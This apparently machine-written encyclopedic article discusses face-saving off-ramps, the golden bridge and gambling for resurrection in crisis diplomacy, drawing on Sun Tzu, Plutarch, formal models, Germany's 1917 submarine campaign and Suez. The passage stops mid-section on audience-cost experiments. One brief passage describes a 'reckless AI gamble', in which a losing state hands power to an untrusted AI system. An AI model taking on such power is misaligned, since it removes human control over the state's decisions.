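# Face-saving off-ramps and the golden bridge in interstate crisis diplomacy

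## What a face-saving way out is

In international politics, an *off-ramp* is a way for a government to stop escalating a crisis, or withdraw from one, with losses it can bear. When one side leaves or creates an off-ramp for its opponent, writers on strategy and negotiation often call it a *golden bridge*. The idea behind both terms is that a government that expects only humiliation or ruin from backing down may prefer to fight on, even at poor odds, so an adversary that wants it to stop has an interest in making retreat tolerable. The best-known case is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States secretly promised to remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey while the Soviet Union removed its missiles from Cuba. Since 2022, politicians and scholars have argued over whether anyone should offer Russia an off-ramp from its war in Ukraine.

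The advice is far older than either case. The people who passed it on disagreed about what the way out is for, and that disagreement still causes trouble when governments try to use it.

### The outlet and the bridge

*The Art of War* is a Chinese military manual about 2,500 years old, traditionally credited to a general named Sun Tzu, though historians dispute the authorship. Its seventh chapter ends by advising commanders not to interfere with an army that is returning home, to leave an outlet free when they surround an army, and not to press a desperate enemy too hard.

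Howell (2025), in *Revisiting Ury's Golden Bridge*, checked several translations of the passage and found no bridge, although modern negotiation writers routinely credit the phrase "golden bridge" to Sun Tzu. The Strategy Bridge's *Rethinking Sun Tzu* (2017) points out that prominent Western strategists keep attributing to him phrases that were never part of his work.

The ninth-century Chinese commentator Tu Mu wrote that the outlet should make the enemy believe there is a road to safety, but that the commander should not let them escape. Soldiers who believe they have a way out will not fight "with the courage of despair". Tu Mu then adds, "After that, you may crush him." In a later Chinese text on sieges, the besieger follows the same logic, surrounding the city but leaving one corner open to display "a route to life". The defenders then fight less stubbornly, and the city falls.

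Other commentators described what happens when there is no way out. Ch'en Hao quoted a saying that birds and beasts at bay use their claws and teeth. Ho Shih told how, in 945, a much larger Khitan army trapped a small Chinese force in near-desert. The wells ran dry and the men squeezed mud for water. Their general, Fu Yen-ch'ing, said they would do better to die than be captured. He attacked under cover of a sandstorm and broke through.

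*The Art of War* has matching advice for a commander's own troops. He should put them on "death ground", where they fight hardest because they have no retreat. Both pieces of advice assume that how a force fights depends on whether it believes it can get away. The German Marshall Fund's *The Return of Classical Strategy*, a commentary on the Iran war, applies the death ground passage to governments: leaders who see no acceptable retreat start to prefer risks they would once have refused.

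Even the old commentaries record a limit to the rule against pursuing desperate men. When the general Huang-fu Sung prepared to attack some rebels who had worn themselves out in a siege, a colleague reminded him of the rule. Huang-fu Sung replied that these men were exhausted, not desperate, and he routed them. The argument for leaving an opponent an outlet is much weaker when the opponent is losing badly but isn't cornered.

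Not every reader takes the passage as a trick. In *試說新語－包圍與突圍* (祝, 2012), the Taiwanese scholar Zhu Zhong-Kang reports the usual interpretation, that the outlet avoids forcing the enemy into a fight to the death. In *《孫子兵法》中「歸師勿遏」與「窮寇勿迫」之新解* (Zhu, 2014), he argues that the neighbouring maxim about the desperate foe tells the commander to spare a beaten enemy out of mercy, and he connects it to the modern law of armed conflict. This is a minority reading and is hard to reconcile with Tu Mu's.

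The golden bridge metaphor comes from Europe, and the oldest story behind it concerns a real bridge. In 480 BC the Persian king Xerxes invaded Greece over a bridge of boats across the Hellespont, the strait between Asia and Europe, and then lost the sea battle of Salamis. Plutarch, in *Themistocles* (translated 1914), relates that the Athenian commander Themistocles proposed breaking the bridge, mainly to hear what his rival Aristides would say. Aristides objected that Xerxes had so far watched the war in comfort from under a golden parasol. If the Greeks trapped him, "he will dare all things", take charge in person and correct his earlier carelessness. Aristides said the Greeks should build a second bridge next to the first rather than break it.

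Themistocles then sent a captive to the king with a private message. It falsely warned that the Greeks were about to destroy the bridge, and said that Themistocles, as a well-wisher, would delay them while Xerxes got away. Faced with this invented deadline, Xerxes left in a hurry. His retreat did not end the war. Part of the Persian army stayed behind under Mardonius, and the Greeks had to stake everything on beating it at Plataea. Plutarch takes the danger from even this fraction of the king's forces as proof that Aristides was right.

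Plutarch's bridge is made of boats. Later versions make it of precious metal, which in Spain was silver. In *Los refranes de la racionalidad en el Quijote*, García Estradé (2018) traces the proverb "for the enemy who flees, make a bridge of silver" to printed collections, the earliest from 1508, and lists several rival origins. Spanish authors from the sixteenth century onward credit Gonzalo Fernández de Córdoba, the general known as the Great Captain. Erasmus credits Alonso of Aragon, who put an enemy army to flight in 1471. Others name Themistocles, and one writer of 1615 cites an Arabic poem. By then the proverb was common enough for Cervantes to joke about it. After a herd of bulls tramples him, Don Quixote staggers up and shouts after them that he is not one of those who believe in silver bridges.

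The English version of the saying had a golden bridge by 1576, when William Lambarde quoted it in a book about Kent. Thomas Fuller explained in 1642 that a good general who gives his enemies a bridge of gold takes away their best weapon, the "necessity to fight whether they will or no". Up to this point, the proverb meant only that a general should not block the road of an enemy who is already running away.

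By the end of the nineteenth century, the phrase had widened to cover threats to a person's dignity as well as to a soldier's life. Brewer, in *Bridge of Gold*, an entry in the 1895 revision of his *Dictionary of Phrase and Fable*, defines it as enabling a man to retreat from a false position "without loss of dignity". Liddell Hart (1960), in *Deterrent or Defense*, gave the same idea as advice to statesmen in the nuclear age: "Never corner an opponent, and always assist him to save face." John F. Kennedy, then a senator running for president, wrote in *Book Review by Senator John F. Kennedy of "Deterrent or Defense"* (1960) that no military expert had better earned a respectful hearing. Kennedy was president during the Cuban missile crisis two years later.

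### From the battlefield to the negotiating table

The best-known version of the golden bridge today is William Ury's. Ury co-founded Harvard's Program on Negotiation, and *William Ury*, a short profile in The Trebuchet, mentions his work on the Colombian peace process and on reducing nuclear tensions. In *Getting Past No* (1991), he set out a five-step method for dealing with people who refuse to agree, and the golden bridge is step four.

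Ury argues that when a negotiator pushes, the pressure emphasizes that the proposal is the negotiator's own, leaves the other side's interests unmet, and makes agreement look like giving in. He advises the negotiator to draw the other side toward agreement instead, and to "reframe a retreat from their position as an advance toward a better solution".

Howell calls Ury's golden bridge the polar opposite of what Sun Tzu meant. In *The Art of War*, a party facing certain defeat escapes through a gap, whereas in Ury's book both parties cross the bridge together. She is right that the purposes differ, and they differ even more in Tu Mu's reading, where the outlet sets the enemy up for a massacre. But both approaches work on an opponent in much the same way, by making stopping look better than fighting on.

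Ury's bridge and Tu Mu's trap can look identical to the government being offered a way out, which is a problem for anyone who makes the offer sincerely. *The Art of War* itself warns commanders that peace proposals without a sworn covenant indicate a plot. (The reading of that line is uncertain, but one commentator took it to mean a treaty with oaths and hostages.) A government in trouble needs some reason to think that the way out will stay open once it has started to take it.

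Howell also compares Sun Tzu's outlet to what negotiators call a BATNA, the best alternative to a negotiated agreement, meaning whatever a party can do without the other side's consent. The comparison helps distinguish the two main terms, because a government may find an off-ramp by itself but needs an opponent who wants it to cross a golden bridge.

### The vocabulary, in one invented crisis

Suppose a country called Aldova lands two hundred soldiers on a small island that its neighbour, Brenn, also claims. Aldova's president tells a televised rally that no Aldovan soldier will ever leave. Brenn sends warships and announces that nothing, not even food, will reach the island until the soldiers go.

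Brenn's threat is an example of *compellence*, which means using threats to make an opponent stop or undo something it is already doing. A threat made before the landing to prevent it would have been deterrence. Compellence is awkward for the target because everyone can see it comply, in this case by watching the soldiers get back on the boats.

The president's speech at the rally also made things worse by creating an *audience cost*, the political price a leader pays for making a public threat or commitment and then backing down. *Face* is broader and means a government's standing in the eyes of its public, its elite, its allies and its rivals. A visible retreat could damage Aldova's standing with all of them even if the president had never given the speech.

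Aldova might find an off-ramp unaided by announcing that the landing was an exercise that has now finished. If nobody would believe that, Brenn could build a golden bridge by letting neutral observers take over the island, agreeing to the joint fishing commission that Aldova has wanted for years, and keeping its ministers quiet about who won. Brenn might first test the idea through a *back channel*, a private line of communication outside formal diplomacy, perhaps through a retired ambassador who knows both foreign ministers. If Aldova refuses, neither government has to explain the refusal.

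The president will want to know what happens after the soldiers leave. An *assurance* is a promise that an opponent who complies will not face punishment or further pressure. Here Brenn would promise to lift the cordon and leave Aldova's other islands alone. But withdrawing the soldiers would cost Aldova its only leverage, and Brenn may then be tempted to take another island. This is a *commitment problem*, in which a bargain fails because one side will later have reason to break it. The two governments may therefore fail to reach a deal even if both prefer it to war.

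Now suppose the president expects her generals to overthrow her within a week of any withdrawal. One of them proposes a night attack on the warships, with perhaps one chance in ten of success. Those are bad odds for Aldova, but the attack may still be the president's best chance of staying in power. Strategists call this *gambling for resurrection*, which means taking a risk that will probably fail because the safe course leads to near-certain loss.

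In a *reckless AI gamble*, a losing state deploys an AI system it does not trust, or hands power to one, in the hope of reversing its position. In a future version of the same scene, such a gamble could replace the night attack without changing the president's reasoning.

### What an off-ramp is not

If Brenn won, it would dictate surrender terms. The loser would give up the means to resist, and Brenn would settle the rest. An off-ramp instead leaves a government in control of its forces and its public account of events, and free to refuse. The terms may still be harsh, since the definition requires only that the government can bear them. It is harder to decide who should judge what the government can bear, because the government has reason to exaggerate the harm.

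A ceasefire stops the shooting but may settle nothing else. Aldova's soldiers could stay on the island under a ceasefire for thirty years. A ceasefire can also be a step toward a way out, though sometimes an unpleasant one. *Identify Off-ramps Now*, published by Dartmouth College's Dickey Center on 28 February 2022, in the first week of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, warned that Vladimir Putin might shell Ukrainian cities until the world pleaded for a ceasefire, then use the pause to demand a face-saving outcome.

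Appeasement is the hardest of the three to separate from a golden bridge, and critics of off-ramps usually have it in mind. To appease a challenger is to grant the substance of its demand in the hope that it will be satisfied. Letting Aldova keep the island would be appeasement, while a fishing commission that Brenn gave Aldova in exchange for leaving would be a golden bridge. Most real offers fall somewhere between. The same Dickey Center statement, which credits the golden bridge to Sun Tzu, called for Putin to have the hope of "claiming some modest gains". Whether that is a bridge or a reward depends on what the gains are and who loses them. Howell warns that in ordinary negotiation, when a relationship is bad enough, the other side may read any attempt at repair as weakness and bully harder.

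### Leader, office and state

A way out can protect the leader personally (life, liberty, perhaps money), the leader and ruling group's hold on power, or the state's security and standing. "Russia needs a way out" and "Putin needs a way out" therefore describe different needs, and an offer that meets one may do nothing for the other.

The Dickey Center statement predicted a humbled army, more unified neighbours and crippling sanctions with no end date for the Russian state. It predicted some mix of coup and uprising against Putin's hold on office, and "likely arrest or death" for Putin himself. Its proposal was mainly meant to address this personal danger by letting him picture surviving the war, so that he would not do more damage trying to avert his own ruin.

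Each danger calls for a different sort of offer. Safe exile protects only Aldova's president. The fishing commission gives her something to show on television, which may keep her in office, but it does not reassure generals who believe Brenn will take the next island as soon as the soldiers leave. They would want a security guarantee, which might not stop voters from removing her.

The interests can also conflict. In the year 404 the Chinese rebel Huan Hsuan met a much smaller loyalist fleet on the Yangtze. Fearing defeat, he had a light boat tied to the side of his war-junk so that he alone could escape at any moment. His men saw the boat and lost the will to fight, which helped the loyalists rout them in an attack with fireships.

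Outsiders often cannot tell whether a government fears for its own survival or the nation's, because a leader afraid of losing office will naturally talk about the survival of the nation. In its commentary on Iran, the German Marshall Fund allows that defeat may threaten the regime or "perhaps the state itself", and leaves open whether Tehran already sees no way back. Washington would need to know which of the two Tehran fears losing before it could design an offer worth accepting.

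## Why a cornered government may gamble instead of retreating

A government that is losing a war or a standoff can retreat now or fight on in the hope of winning. A simple model compares the two options using the value to the decision-maker of victory (V), defeat (L) and retreat (R), and the chance of winning (p).

Fighting on leads to victory with probability p and to defeat with probability 1 − p, so its average value is pV + (1 − p)L. The government does better by fighting when

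pV + (1 − p)L > R.

Subtracting L from both sides leaves p(V − L) > R − L. Victory is worth more than defeat, so V − L is positive, and dividing by it gives

p > (R − L) / (V − L).

A government deciding whether to retreat can compare its chance of winning with how good retreat would be on a scale from defeat to victory. If retreat is a third of the way up that scale, the government should fight on only if its chance of winning is better than one in three.

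Suppose V = 100, L = 0 and p = 0.10, so that fighting on is worth 10. If retreat is worth 5, the threshold is 0.05 and the government refuses to retreat, even though it has a 90% chance of losing. If retreat is worth 15, the threshold is 0.15 and the government accepts. The military situation is the same in both cases, and the opponent hasn't had to offer much, since a retreat worth 15 is still far closer to defeat than to victory.

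When R equals L, the threshold is zero, so a government that expects the same punishment for retreating as for losing should fight on if it has any chance of winning.

Military pressure mostly affects p, while an off-ramp affects R. Either can lead to a retreat, but pressure can also make retreating less attractive, for example if sanctions will stay in place after a withdrawal. The cases below keep V at 100 and L at 0.

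| Case | R | p | Value of fighting on | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 5 | 0.10 | 10 | Fight on |
| An off-ramp improves retreat | 15 | 0.10 | 10 | Retreat |
| Pressure cuts the chance of winning | 5 | 0.04 | 4 | Retreat |
| The same pressure also makes retreat worse | 2 | 0.04 | 4 | Fight on |
| Retreat brings the same punishment as defeat | 0 | 0.01 | 1 | Fight on |

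An opponent can also threaten to make defeat worse. If the value of defeat, L, falls to −100 while the value of retreat stays at 5, the chance of winning needed to justify a gamble rises to 0.525, so a government with a one-in-ten chance should retreat. But the threat works only if the government believes that retreating will spare it the threatened punishment.

In the model, the choice is final, but a real government can fight for another month and then choose again. Delay is attractive if the same retreat will still be available later, which is why Themistocles invented a deadline for Xerxes. The four numbers are also the government's beliefs, and it can be badly wrong about any of them.

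### When a leader has nothing more to lose

A leader's likely gains and losses from a war may be very different from the country's. Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, treated war as a principal-agent problem, which is the problem of getting someone who acts on your behalf to do what you would want. The public is the principal and the chief executive is the agent, who knows far more about the war than the public does.

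Even when voters can't judge a leader's decisions, they can see how a war turns out and remove her if it goes badly. This discourages foolish wars. Once a war is going badly, though, the same threat encourages her to prolong it, because voters would remove her for a poor settlement and can do nothing worse to her if the war ends in disaster. Economists describe insolvent banks in the same way. Once the owners' money is gone, they can make a very risky bet without losing any more of it, because somebody else covers the losses.

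Suppose that withdrawing from the island is worth 50 to Aldova as a country, on a scale where defeat is 0 and victory is 100. Aldova should fight only if its chance of winning is better than even. But if the president cares only about staying in office, and only victory will keep her there, then retreat and defeat are both worth 0 to her. She should therefore attack even if the chance of winning is one in ten, although withdrawing would be better for the country.

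A leader doesn't need to enjoy risk to gamble. *Risky but Rational* (Goemans and Fey, 2008) models leaders who must keep the loyalty of some fraction of the people who can remove them. That requirement alone can make them act like gamblers, because a safe result that leaves a leader just short of the support she needs is no better for her than a catastrophe.

A weakness of the argument is that most leaders care about more than staying in office. A president who cares how many of her soldiers die, or how historians will judge her, prefers retreat to defeat even if either would end her career. The argument is strongest for leaders who face something much worse than losing office.

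### Which leaders fight on

In *Fighting for Survival*, the political scientist Hein Goemans (2000) explained long wars by what happens to leaders afterwards. He distinguished three fates: staying in power, losing power, and losing power and also facing exile, imprisonment or death. Comparing democracies, dictatorships and mixed regimes, he found that only the leaders of mixed regimes were likely to suffer the worst fate whether they lost a war moderately or disastrously.

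In *War and Punishment*, his book of the same year, Goemans describes mixed regimes as governments of several competing groups that shut much of the population out of power. Such a regime has usually repressed enough people to make dangerous enemies, but it lacks a dictator's means of suppressing them after a failure. For its leaders R is close to L, so Goemans expects them to continue a losing war, hoping for a reversal. He expects democracies to withdraw quickly to satisfy the public, and dictators to withdraw before their internal enemies can overthrow them. The data in his article fit the main prediction, since wars that a mixed regime was losing lasted longer than other wars and killed more soldiers on both sides.

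Democracies are harder to fit into this account. The threshold depends on the gap between R and L, so a prime minister who will lose office after either a modest or a complete defeat has the incentive to gamble that Downs and Rocke describe, however comfortable her retirement. Nakao (2022) examines the claim that democracies are slow to accept bad terms to end a war because their leaders face severe penalties for abandoning a prewar commitment too soon. A rival claim, that democratic armies fight less effectively as a war drags on, also explains why democracies seldom win long wars. Nakao finds that the two claims lead to similar predictions about military strategy, so the record of who wins doesn't settle whether democratic leaders are slow to accept bad terms.

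The broader claim, that leaders concede more when losing is less dangerous to them personally, has better support. Debs and Goemans (2010) formalized it in *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War*, and their model successfully predicts which kinds of nondemocratic regime get involved in wars. Prorok tested a related idea on a random sample of civil wars between 1980 and 2010. Leaders who were responsible for the war were less likely to end it or make concessions, and their wars were more likely to end in an extreme outcome. These leaders were also more likely than others to be punished after fighting badly, so they had more reason to be afraid.

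Comparisons like these can mislead, because the leaders who start wars may simply be more stubborn. Krcmaric avoided part of this problem by studying the effects of an outside shock, the British police's arrest of the former Chilean ruler Augusto Pinochet in October 1998. It was the first time a foreign state had arrested a former leader for international crimes, and it suddenly made exile look less safe for any ruler with atrocities on his record. Before 1998, leaders' responsibility for atrocities made no difference to whether they went into exile or how long civil conflicts lasted. After 1998, leaders responsible for atrocities were less likely to go into exile, and civil conflicts lasted longer.

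In the model's terms, the arrest lowered R for one group of leaders without changing their military prospects, and they behaved roughly as the threshold predicts. The evidence comes from civil wars, where the loser often has no country left to govern, so the effect may be weaker between states. In 1998 governments also adopted the treaty founding the International Criminal Court, so it is hard to attribute the leaders' behavior to the arrest alone.

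### The psychology of losses

Leaders facing a loss may not weigh the odds coolly. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky based prospect theory, published in 1979, on how people actually choose. They asked people to choose between losing 3,000 for certain and an 80 percent chance of losing 4,000. Ninety-two percent took the gamble, although its average loss was larger. When the same sums were gains, 80 percent took the certain 3,000. People judge outcomes against a reference point, usually what they have or think they ought to have, and below that point many will accept bad odds to avoid a sure loss.

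The effect can be large enough to make a government reject an offer it would otherwise accept. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman estimated curves for how people weigh losses and probabilities. If a government follows those curves, takes victory as its reference point and has one chance in ten of winning, it will retreat only if retreat is worth at least about 25, compared with 10 under the plain formula. It would therefore reject the offer of 15 that worked earlier. Most of the difference arises because people give too much weight to a small chance of avoiding a loss altogether.

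If the same government takes total defeat as its reference point, so that anything better counts as a gain, the figure drops to about 15. An off-ramp might therefore succeed partly by changing what a government compares the outcome with, which is one way to read Ury's advice to present retreat as an advance. But nobody can observe a cabinet's reference point directly, and analysts can easily pick one afterwards that fits whatever the cabinet did. The curves also come from 25 graduate students choosing between sums of money. Ministers may choose differently, because they argue with one another before deciding and have usually spent years competing for a job that may attract unusual people.

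### Germany's submarine decision, January 1917

By the winter of 1916–17, Germany had held off its enemies for more than two years, but Britain's naval blockade was causing hunger at home. The navy wanted to begin unrestricted submarine warfare, sinking merchant ships around the British Isles without warning, including neutral ones. Germany had backed away from such campaigns in 1915 and 1916 to avoid war with the United States.

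Admiral Henning von Holtzendorff, the chief of the naval staff, argued for trying again. In *Unrestricted Submarine Warfare (December 22, 1916)*, Holtzendorff (1916) calculated that about 10.75 million tons of shipping supplied Britain. Submarines would sink 600,000 tons a month, or 3 million in five months, and frighten away another 1.2 million tons of neutral shipping. He expected that losing about 39 percent of its supply traffic in a year of poor harvests would force Britain to ask for peace before August. He thought war with America so serious that Germany should do everything to avoid it, but wrote that "no other choice remains to us".

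General Erich Ludendorff, who ran the army with Field Marshal Paul von Hindenburg, later described the choice in nearly the same terms as the model. In his memoir, which Gay (2026) excerpts in *Germany Unleashes the U-Boats*, he weighed the problem of obtaining peace, the chance of defeat without the submarines, and the possibility of victory with them. He doubted that any peace offer would succeed, and he thought that "if the war lasted our defeat seemed inevitable". With peace apparently out of reach and defeat the alternative, even a modest chance of victory was enough to justify using the submarines.

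Germany and its allies offered peace talks on 12 December without naming terms, and their enemies refused. On 31 January the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, told a parliamentary committee that only "a totally defeated people" could accept the enemy's conditions, according to a newspaper report headed *Germany's Last Gamble*. He was saying that retreating would be no better than losing.

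He may have been wrong. President Woodrow Wilson had been trying to bring the two sides together, partly at Germany's request, and had asked each to state its aims. A German parliamentary inquiry concluded in 1920 that there had been a real opportunity for talks. It cited American financial pressure on Britain and a message from the Pope that the enemy was inclined to negotiate if Germany disclosed something of its terms. Yet two days before the submarine decision, Berlin sent its ambassador in Washington a message telling him to stall on the question of terms, and the army had a pledge about restoring Belgium removed from that message.

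Karl Helfferich, the vice-chancellor, had opposed the submarine campaign but still thought the inquiry's hopes were unrealistic. He argued that the enemy's terms would have taken Alsace-Lorraine and other territory from Germany, and that even a peace restoring the prewar borders would have led to bitter struggles at home. The inquiry claimed only that talks could have begun, not that they would have produced a settlement Germany could bear. Everyone involved was writing after the defeat and had a reputation to protect.

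On 8 January, the army and navy settled the matter between themselves and agreed to replace the chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, if he resisted. The next evening, at Pless Castle in Silesia, the Kaiser approved the plan in a meeting of about half an hour. Bethmann Hollweg gave way, although he observed at the meeting that the navy's prospects were "not capable of being demonstrated by proof" (Sass, 2017, *Germany's Fateful Gamble*).

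For several months, the submarines sank ships at or above the rate the navy had forecast. Britain rationed food, moved its merchant ships into escorted convoys, and didn't ask for peace. The United States declared war on 6 April.

A gamble for resurrection is one possible explanation. Germany was the sort of mixed regime Goemans describes, with an elected parliament and a chancellor who answered to the Kaiser. *The Third Supreme Command and German War Aims (May 11, 1918)*, an editorial note in the archive German History in Documents and Images (GHDI), explains that the ruling classes expected a compromise peace to take away their power and privileges, and victory to confirm them. That would keep R low for the decision-makers whatever the enemy offered.

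But Germany had the same kind of regime in March 1916, when the Kaiser sided with Bethmann Hollweg against the same proposal. In the meantime the navy had acquired more submarines, Germany had beaten Romania, the peace offer had failed, and Hindenburg and Ludendorff had taken over the army with enormous public support. Regime type may help explain why German leaders were open to a gamble, but it can't explain why they took it when they did. Defeat also didn't ruin all of them, since Hindenburg became president in 1925.

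Overconfidence is a serious rival explanation. Holtzendorff called success guaranteed, and *Total Rhetoric, Limited War*, a study of the campaign, describes the navy's promise as victory by slide rule. If the generals put their chances at 90 percent, they would have refused any retreat that wasn't nearly as good as victory, and better peace terms would hardly have tempted them. In a telegram to the chancellor on 23 December, Hindenburg cited Germany's "strong military position" as a reason not to take up Wilson's offer. This is hard to reconcile with Ludendorff's later gloom, though the two men may have thought Germany was still strong but weakening relative to its enemies.

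Prospect theory also fits, since German troops stood on foreign soil almost everywhere and any realistic peace would have felt like a loss. But it fits so easily that the case is a poor test of the theory. *Germany's 'last card'* (Stibbe and Mombauer 2009) lists historians' other explanations, including the ambitious war aims of German industry and agriculture, revenge for the blockade, and a wish to lift morale in a hungry winter. Ambitious war aims raise V, which lowers the threshold just as a bad retreat does.

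An off-ramp might have helped Bethmann Hollweg. He later wrote that he could have resisted the generals only by pointing to a tangible prospect of an acceptable peace, and he told the inquiry that an encouraging answer to the December offer would have given him the means to fight the decision. A better way to retreat might not have changed Ludendorff's mind, but it could have given his opponents in Berlin an argument. Wilson did renew his offer, but the ambassador's report of it reached Berlin on 28 January, after some of the submarines had sailed. Officials told the chancellor that recalling them was technically impossible.

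### Why many losing governments settle

Many governments lose wars without making a last desperate gamble. This is consistent with the model, in which a leader with poor odds and a tolerable way to retreat should retreat. Studies of long wars also tend to miss the governments that left early because they had an acceptable way out.

One should usually expect a settlement. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, showed that under very broad conditions there is some agreement that both sides would prefer to fighting. The winning side saves lives and money if the loser stops, so it has reason to offer something in return for a retreat. R therefore depends partly on what the opponent offers, and anyone who blames a war on a cornered loser also has to explain why a better offer never came. One reason is private information, since the winner can't easily tell how bad retreat really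 looks to the loser. Another is doubt that the winner will keep its promises. A third, from Goemans's argument, is that the danger to a leader may come from people the winner doesn't control, as when Brenn can offer Aldova a fishing commission but can't stop a coup there.

Leaders can also make retreat easier for themselves by blaming someone else. Quiroz Flores, Bäck and colleagues (2017) found that interstate wars ending in defeat were shorter when the losing side replaced its foreign minister. They take this as evidence that a leader doesn't have to keep fighting to escape punishment at home. However, they didn't test whether the sacked minister took the blame. The replacement also may not have caused the peace, since a leader who has already decided to settle may change ministers for that reason.

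Germany eventually did something similar on a larger scale. In the spring of 1918, Ludendorff gambled again with a major offensive, which failed and used up his best troops. At the end of September, the generals told the Kaiser that the war was lost. Ludendorff then wanted the parliamentary parties brought into the government so that politicians, rather than the army, would have to ask for the armistice.

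## How leaders pay for backing down at home, and what lowers the price

Aldova's president increased the political penalty she would face at home for retreating when she told a rally that no soldier would ever leave the island. Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, based a theory of crises on that added penalty. Most later research on how leaders back down in front of their own public either builds on the theory or disputes it.

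### How a threat gains force and then blocks retreat

In Fearon's model, two governments confront each other in public, and at any moment either leader can attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down loses whatever the dispute is about, and that loss is the same whenever she does it. She also incurs an audience cost, abroad as well as at home, which rises as the confrontation goes on and she makes more demands or moves more troops.

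A public threat is informative because backing down would do the leader growing political damage at home. If leaders could retract threats without consequence, anyone would make them and nobody would learn much from hearing one. A leader who has no intention of fighting has a reason to avoid a threat that voters will punish her for retracting, so a leader who makes one anyway is more likely to mean it.

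The domestic penalty for backing down can also change what a leader wants to do. A leader who entered the crisis unwilling to fight may, after enough speeches, prefer fighting to a humiliating retreat. Fearon calls this lock-in. The economist Thomas Schelling had earlier described the same tactic with a teenage driver who wins a game of chicken by throwing out the steering wheel. If one government locks itself in and the other notices in time, the other gives way. If both lock themselves in before either notices, they may fight over something that neither thought worth a war at the start.

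In the model from the previous section, an audience cost of *a* comes off the value of retreat, so a leader does better by fighting on when

p > (R − a − L) / (V − L).

Suppose again that victory is worth 100 to Aldova's president, defeat 0 and retreat 15, and that she has one chance in ten of winning. Without the speech, she retreats. If the speech adds an audience cost of 8, retreat is worth only 7, the threshold falls to 0.07, and she fights at the same odds. (This assumes that voters punish her for retreating and not for losing, since a president who fights and loses has at least kept her word.)

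Brenn may now decide that the island isn't worth a battle, which is what the speech was for. But if Brenn still wants her out, it has to add concessions worth more than 3 points or help her reduce the 8. Brenn may sacrifice much less by helping her reduce the 8, because it might not have to give up anything it values.

The political penalty for backing down depends on what leaders say as well as on troop movements. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, show experimentally that American presidents can raise or lower it through rhetoric alone, before any fighting starts. Private threats mostly avoid the penalty because voters can't punish a leader for retracting a threat they never heard.

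### Looking for the cost in real crises

If audience costs matter as much as Fearon thought, historians should be able to find leaders who suffered them. In *The Cost of Empty Threats*, Snyder and Borghard (2011) searched crises since 1945 and found hardly any. The clearest evidence would be voters who opposed using force but still punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat to use it, and Snyder and Borghard found no clear case of this.

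The Suez crisis of 1956 should have produced a backlash at home against the British and French leaders who backed down, because their public threat was specific and failed visibly. In July, President Gamal Abdel Nasser of Egypt nationalized the Suez Canal, which a British- and French-owned company had run. Britain and France secretly arranged for Israel to invade Egypt, then gave both sides twelve hours to pull back from the canal and demanded that Egypt let British and French troops occupy positions along it. Egypt refused. Britain and France bombed airfields and landed a small force at one end of the canal, but stopped within days when the United States threatened to cut off Britain's access to dollars.

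British voters hardly seemed to mind that Prime Minister Anthony Eden backed down at Suez in 1956. At the start of November, 44 percent thought military action was wrong and 37 percent thought it was right. Just after the ceasefire, 53 percent agreed with the way Eden had handled the crisis. His critics attacked him for using force at all or for lying to Parliament about Israel, and very few complained that he had failed to carry out his threat. Eden resigned in January 1957 because of his health, although some hawks in his party may have encouraged him to go. The Conservatives increased their majority at the next election. In France, satisfaction with Prime Minister Guy Mollet rose from 29 percent before the crisis to 39 percent the following March.

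President Jimmy Carter would probably have suffered for looking weak in the Iran hostage crisis even if he had never threatened force, so his case is poor evidence that voters punish leaders for backing down from threats. After Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979, his approval rose from 32 to 61 percent, and 70 percent of Americans opposed bombing Iran's main oil terminal even if Iran put the hostages on trial. By January 1980, 58 percent thought he should have taken stronger action. Pressure from this more hawkish public helped push him into threatening force in April. A rescue mission failed, and he lost the election that November.

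Snyder and Borghard argue that voters care much more about the policy itself than about whether their leader is consistent. A public that never wanted a war may be relieved when its leader drops a threat to start one. They also point out that voters can resent national humiliation even when no one has made a threat. The best off-ramp therefore depends on what voters object to. A good excuse for changing course helps a leader whose voters dislike broken promises, but it may do little for one whose voters want the disputed territory.

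Leaders also rarely trap themselves in the way the theory describes. Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, who studied threats in twentieth-century crises, found none that created a commitment the government didn't already have. Governments usually warned of "grave consequences" without saying what these would be, which let them back down later. A leader can say that the threat didn't cover what the opponent did, that a concession elsewhere has settled the matter, or that a small gesture such as an Olympic boycott was the promised response. The Reagan administration dropped a threat against Nicaragua after it learned that the Soviet Union was not sending MiG fighters there. Such excuses work better when the opponent goes along with them.

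The theory also requires the opponent to recognize that backing down would hurt the leader at home. Nasser apparently drew the opposite conclusion about Eden, finding his ultimatum less frightening because Eden had to answer to voters. Nasser's adviser Mohammed Heikal recalled that films of a huge antiwar rally in Trafalgar Square persuaded Nasser to cancel plans to go into hiding and fight as a guerrilla.

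The historian Marc Trachtenberg reached similarly skeptical conclusions in 2012. Slantchev replied that some of his criticism is misplaced, because the theory doesn't claim that democracies are better than other governments at creating audience costs. Snyder and Borghard, however, read Fearon as predicting that democracies and other accountable governments will tend to win crises.

Defenders of the theory also answer that a leader who expects heavy punishment won't bluff, so audience costs could be large and still almost never appear in the historical record. Snyder and Borghard reply that leaders do sometimes get caught bluffing, and that anyone can check what happened to them. This is fair, but the choice of cases can hide audience costs in another way. Trachtenberg picked crises "that were settled without war", according to *Chapter 5 Audience costs (Week 7)*, a set of course notes on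 the debate. That sample is reasonable for testing whether public threats win crises but poor for testing whether they block retreat, because a leader who could no longer back down would probably have gone to war and so been excluded.

In *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War*, Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2018) tried to estimate each country's audience costs from its behavior in disputes, without assuming that democracies have higher ones. Their estimates depend on whether a country has a free press, how it appoints and removes its leader, and whether it has a historical rival. They also conclude that higher audience costs make a country more willing to start disputes but would make the world more peaceful, because potential opponents would leave that country alone. These estimates can't settle whether Snyder and Borghard are right, because the method assumes that audience costs exist.

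### Explanations that soften the blow

Experiments avoid the problem of leaders choosing their own crises. A researcher writes several versions of a crisis, gives each to a random group of people, and asks whether they approve of the leader. In the usual design, the audience cost is the difference in approval between a leader who stays out of a conflict and one who threatens to intervene and then doesn't.

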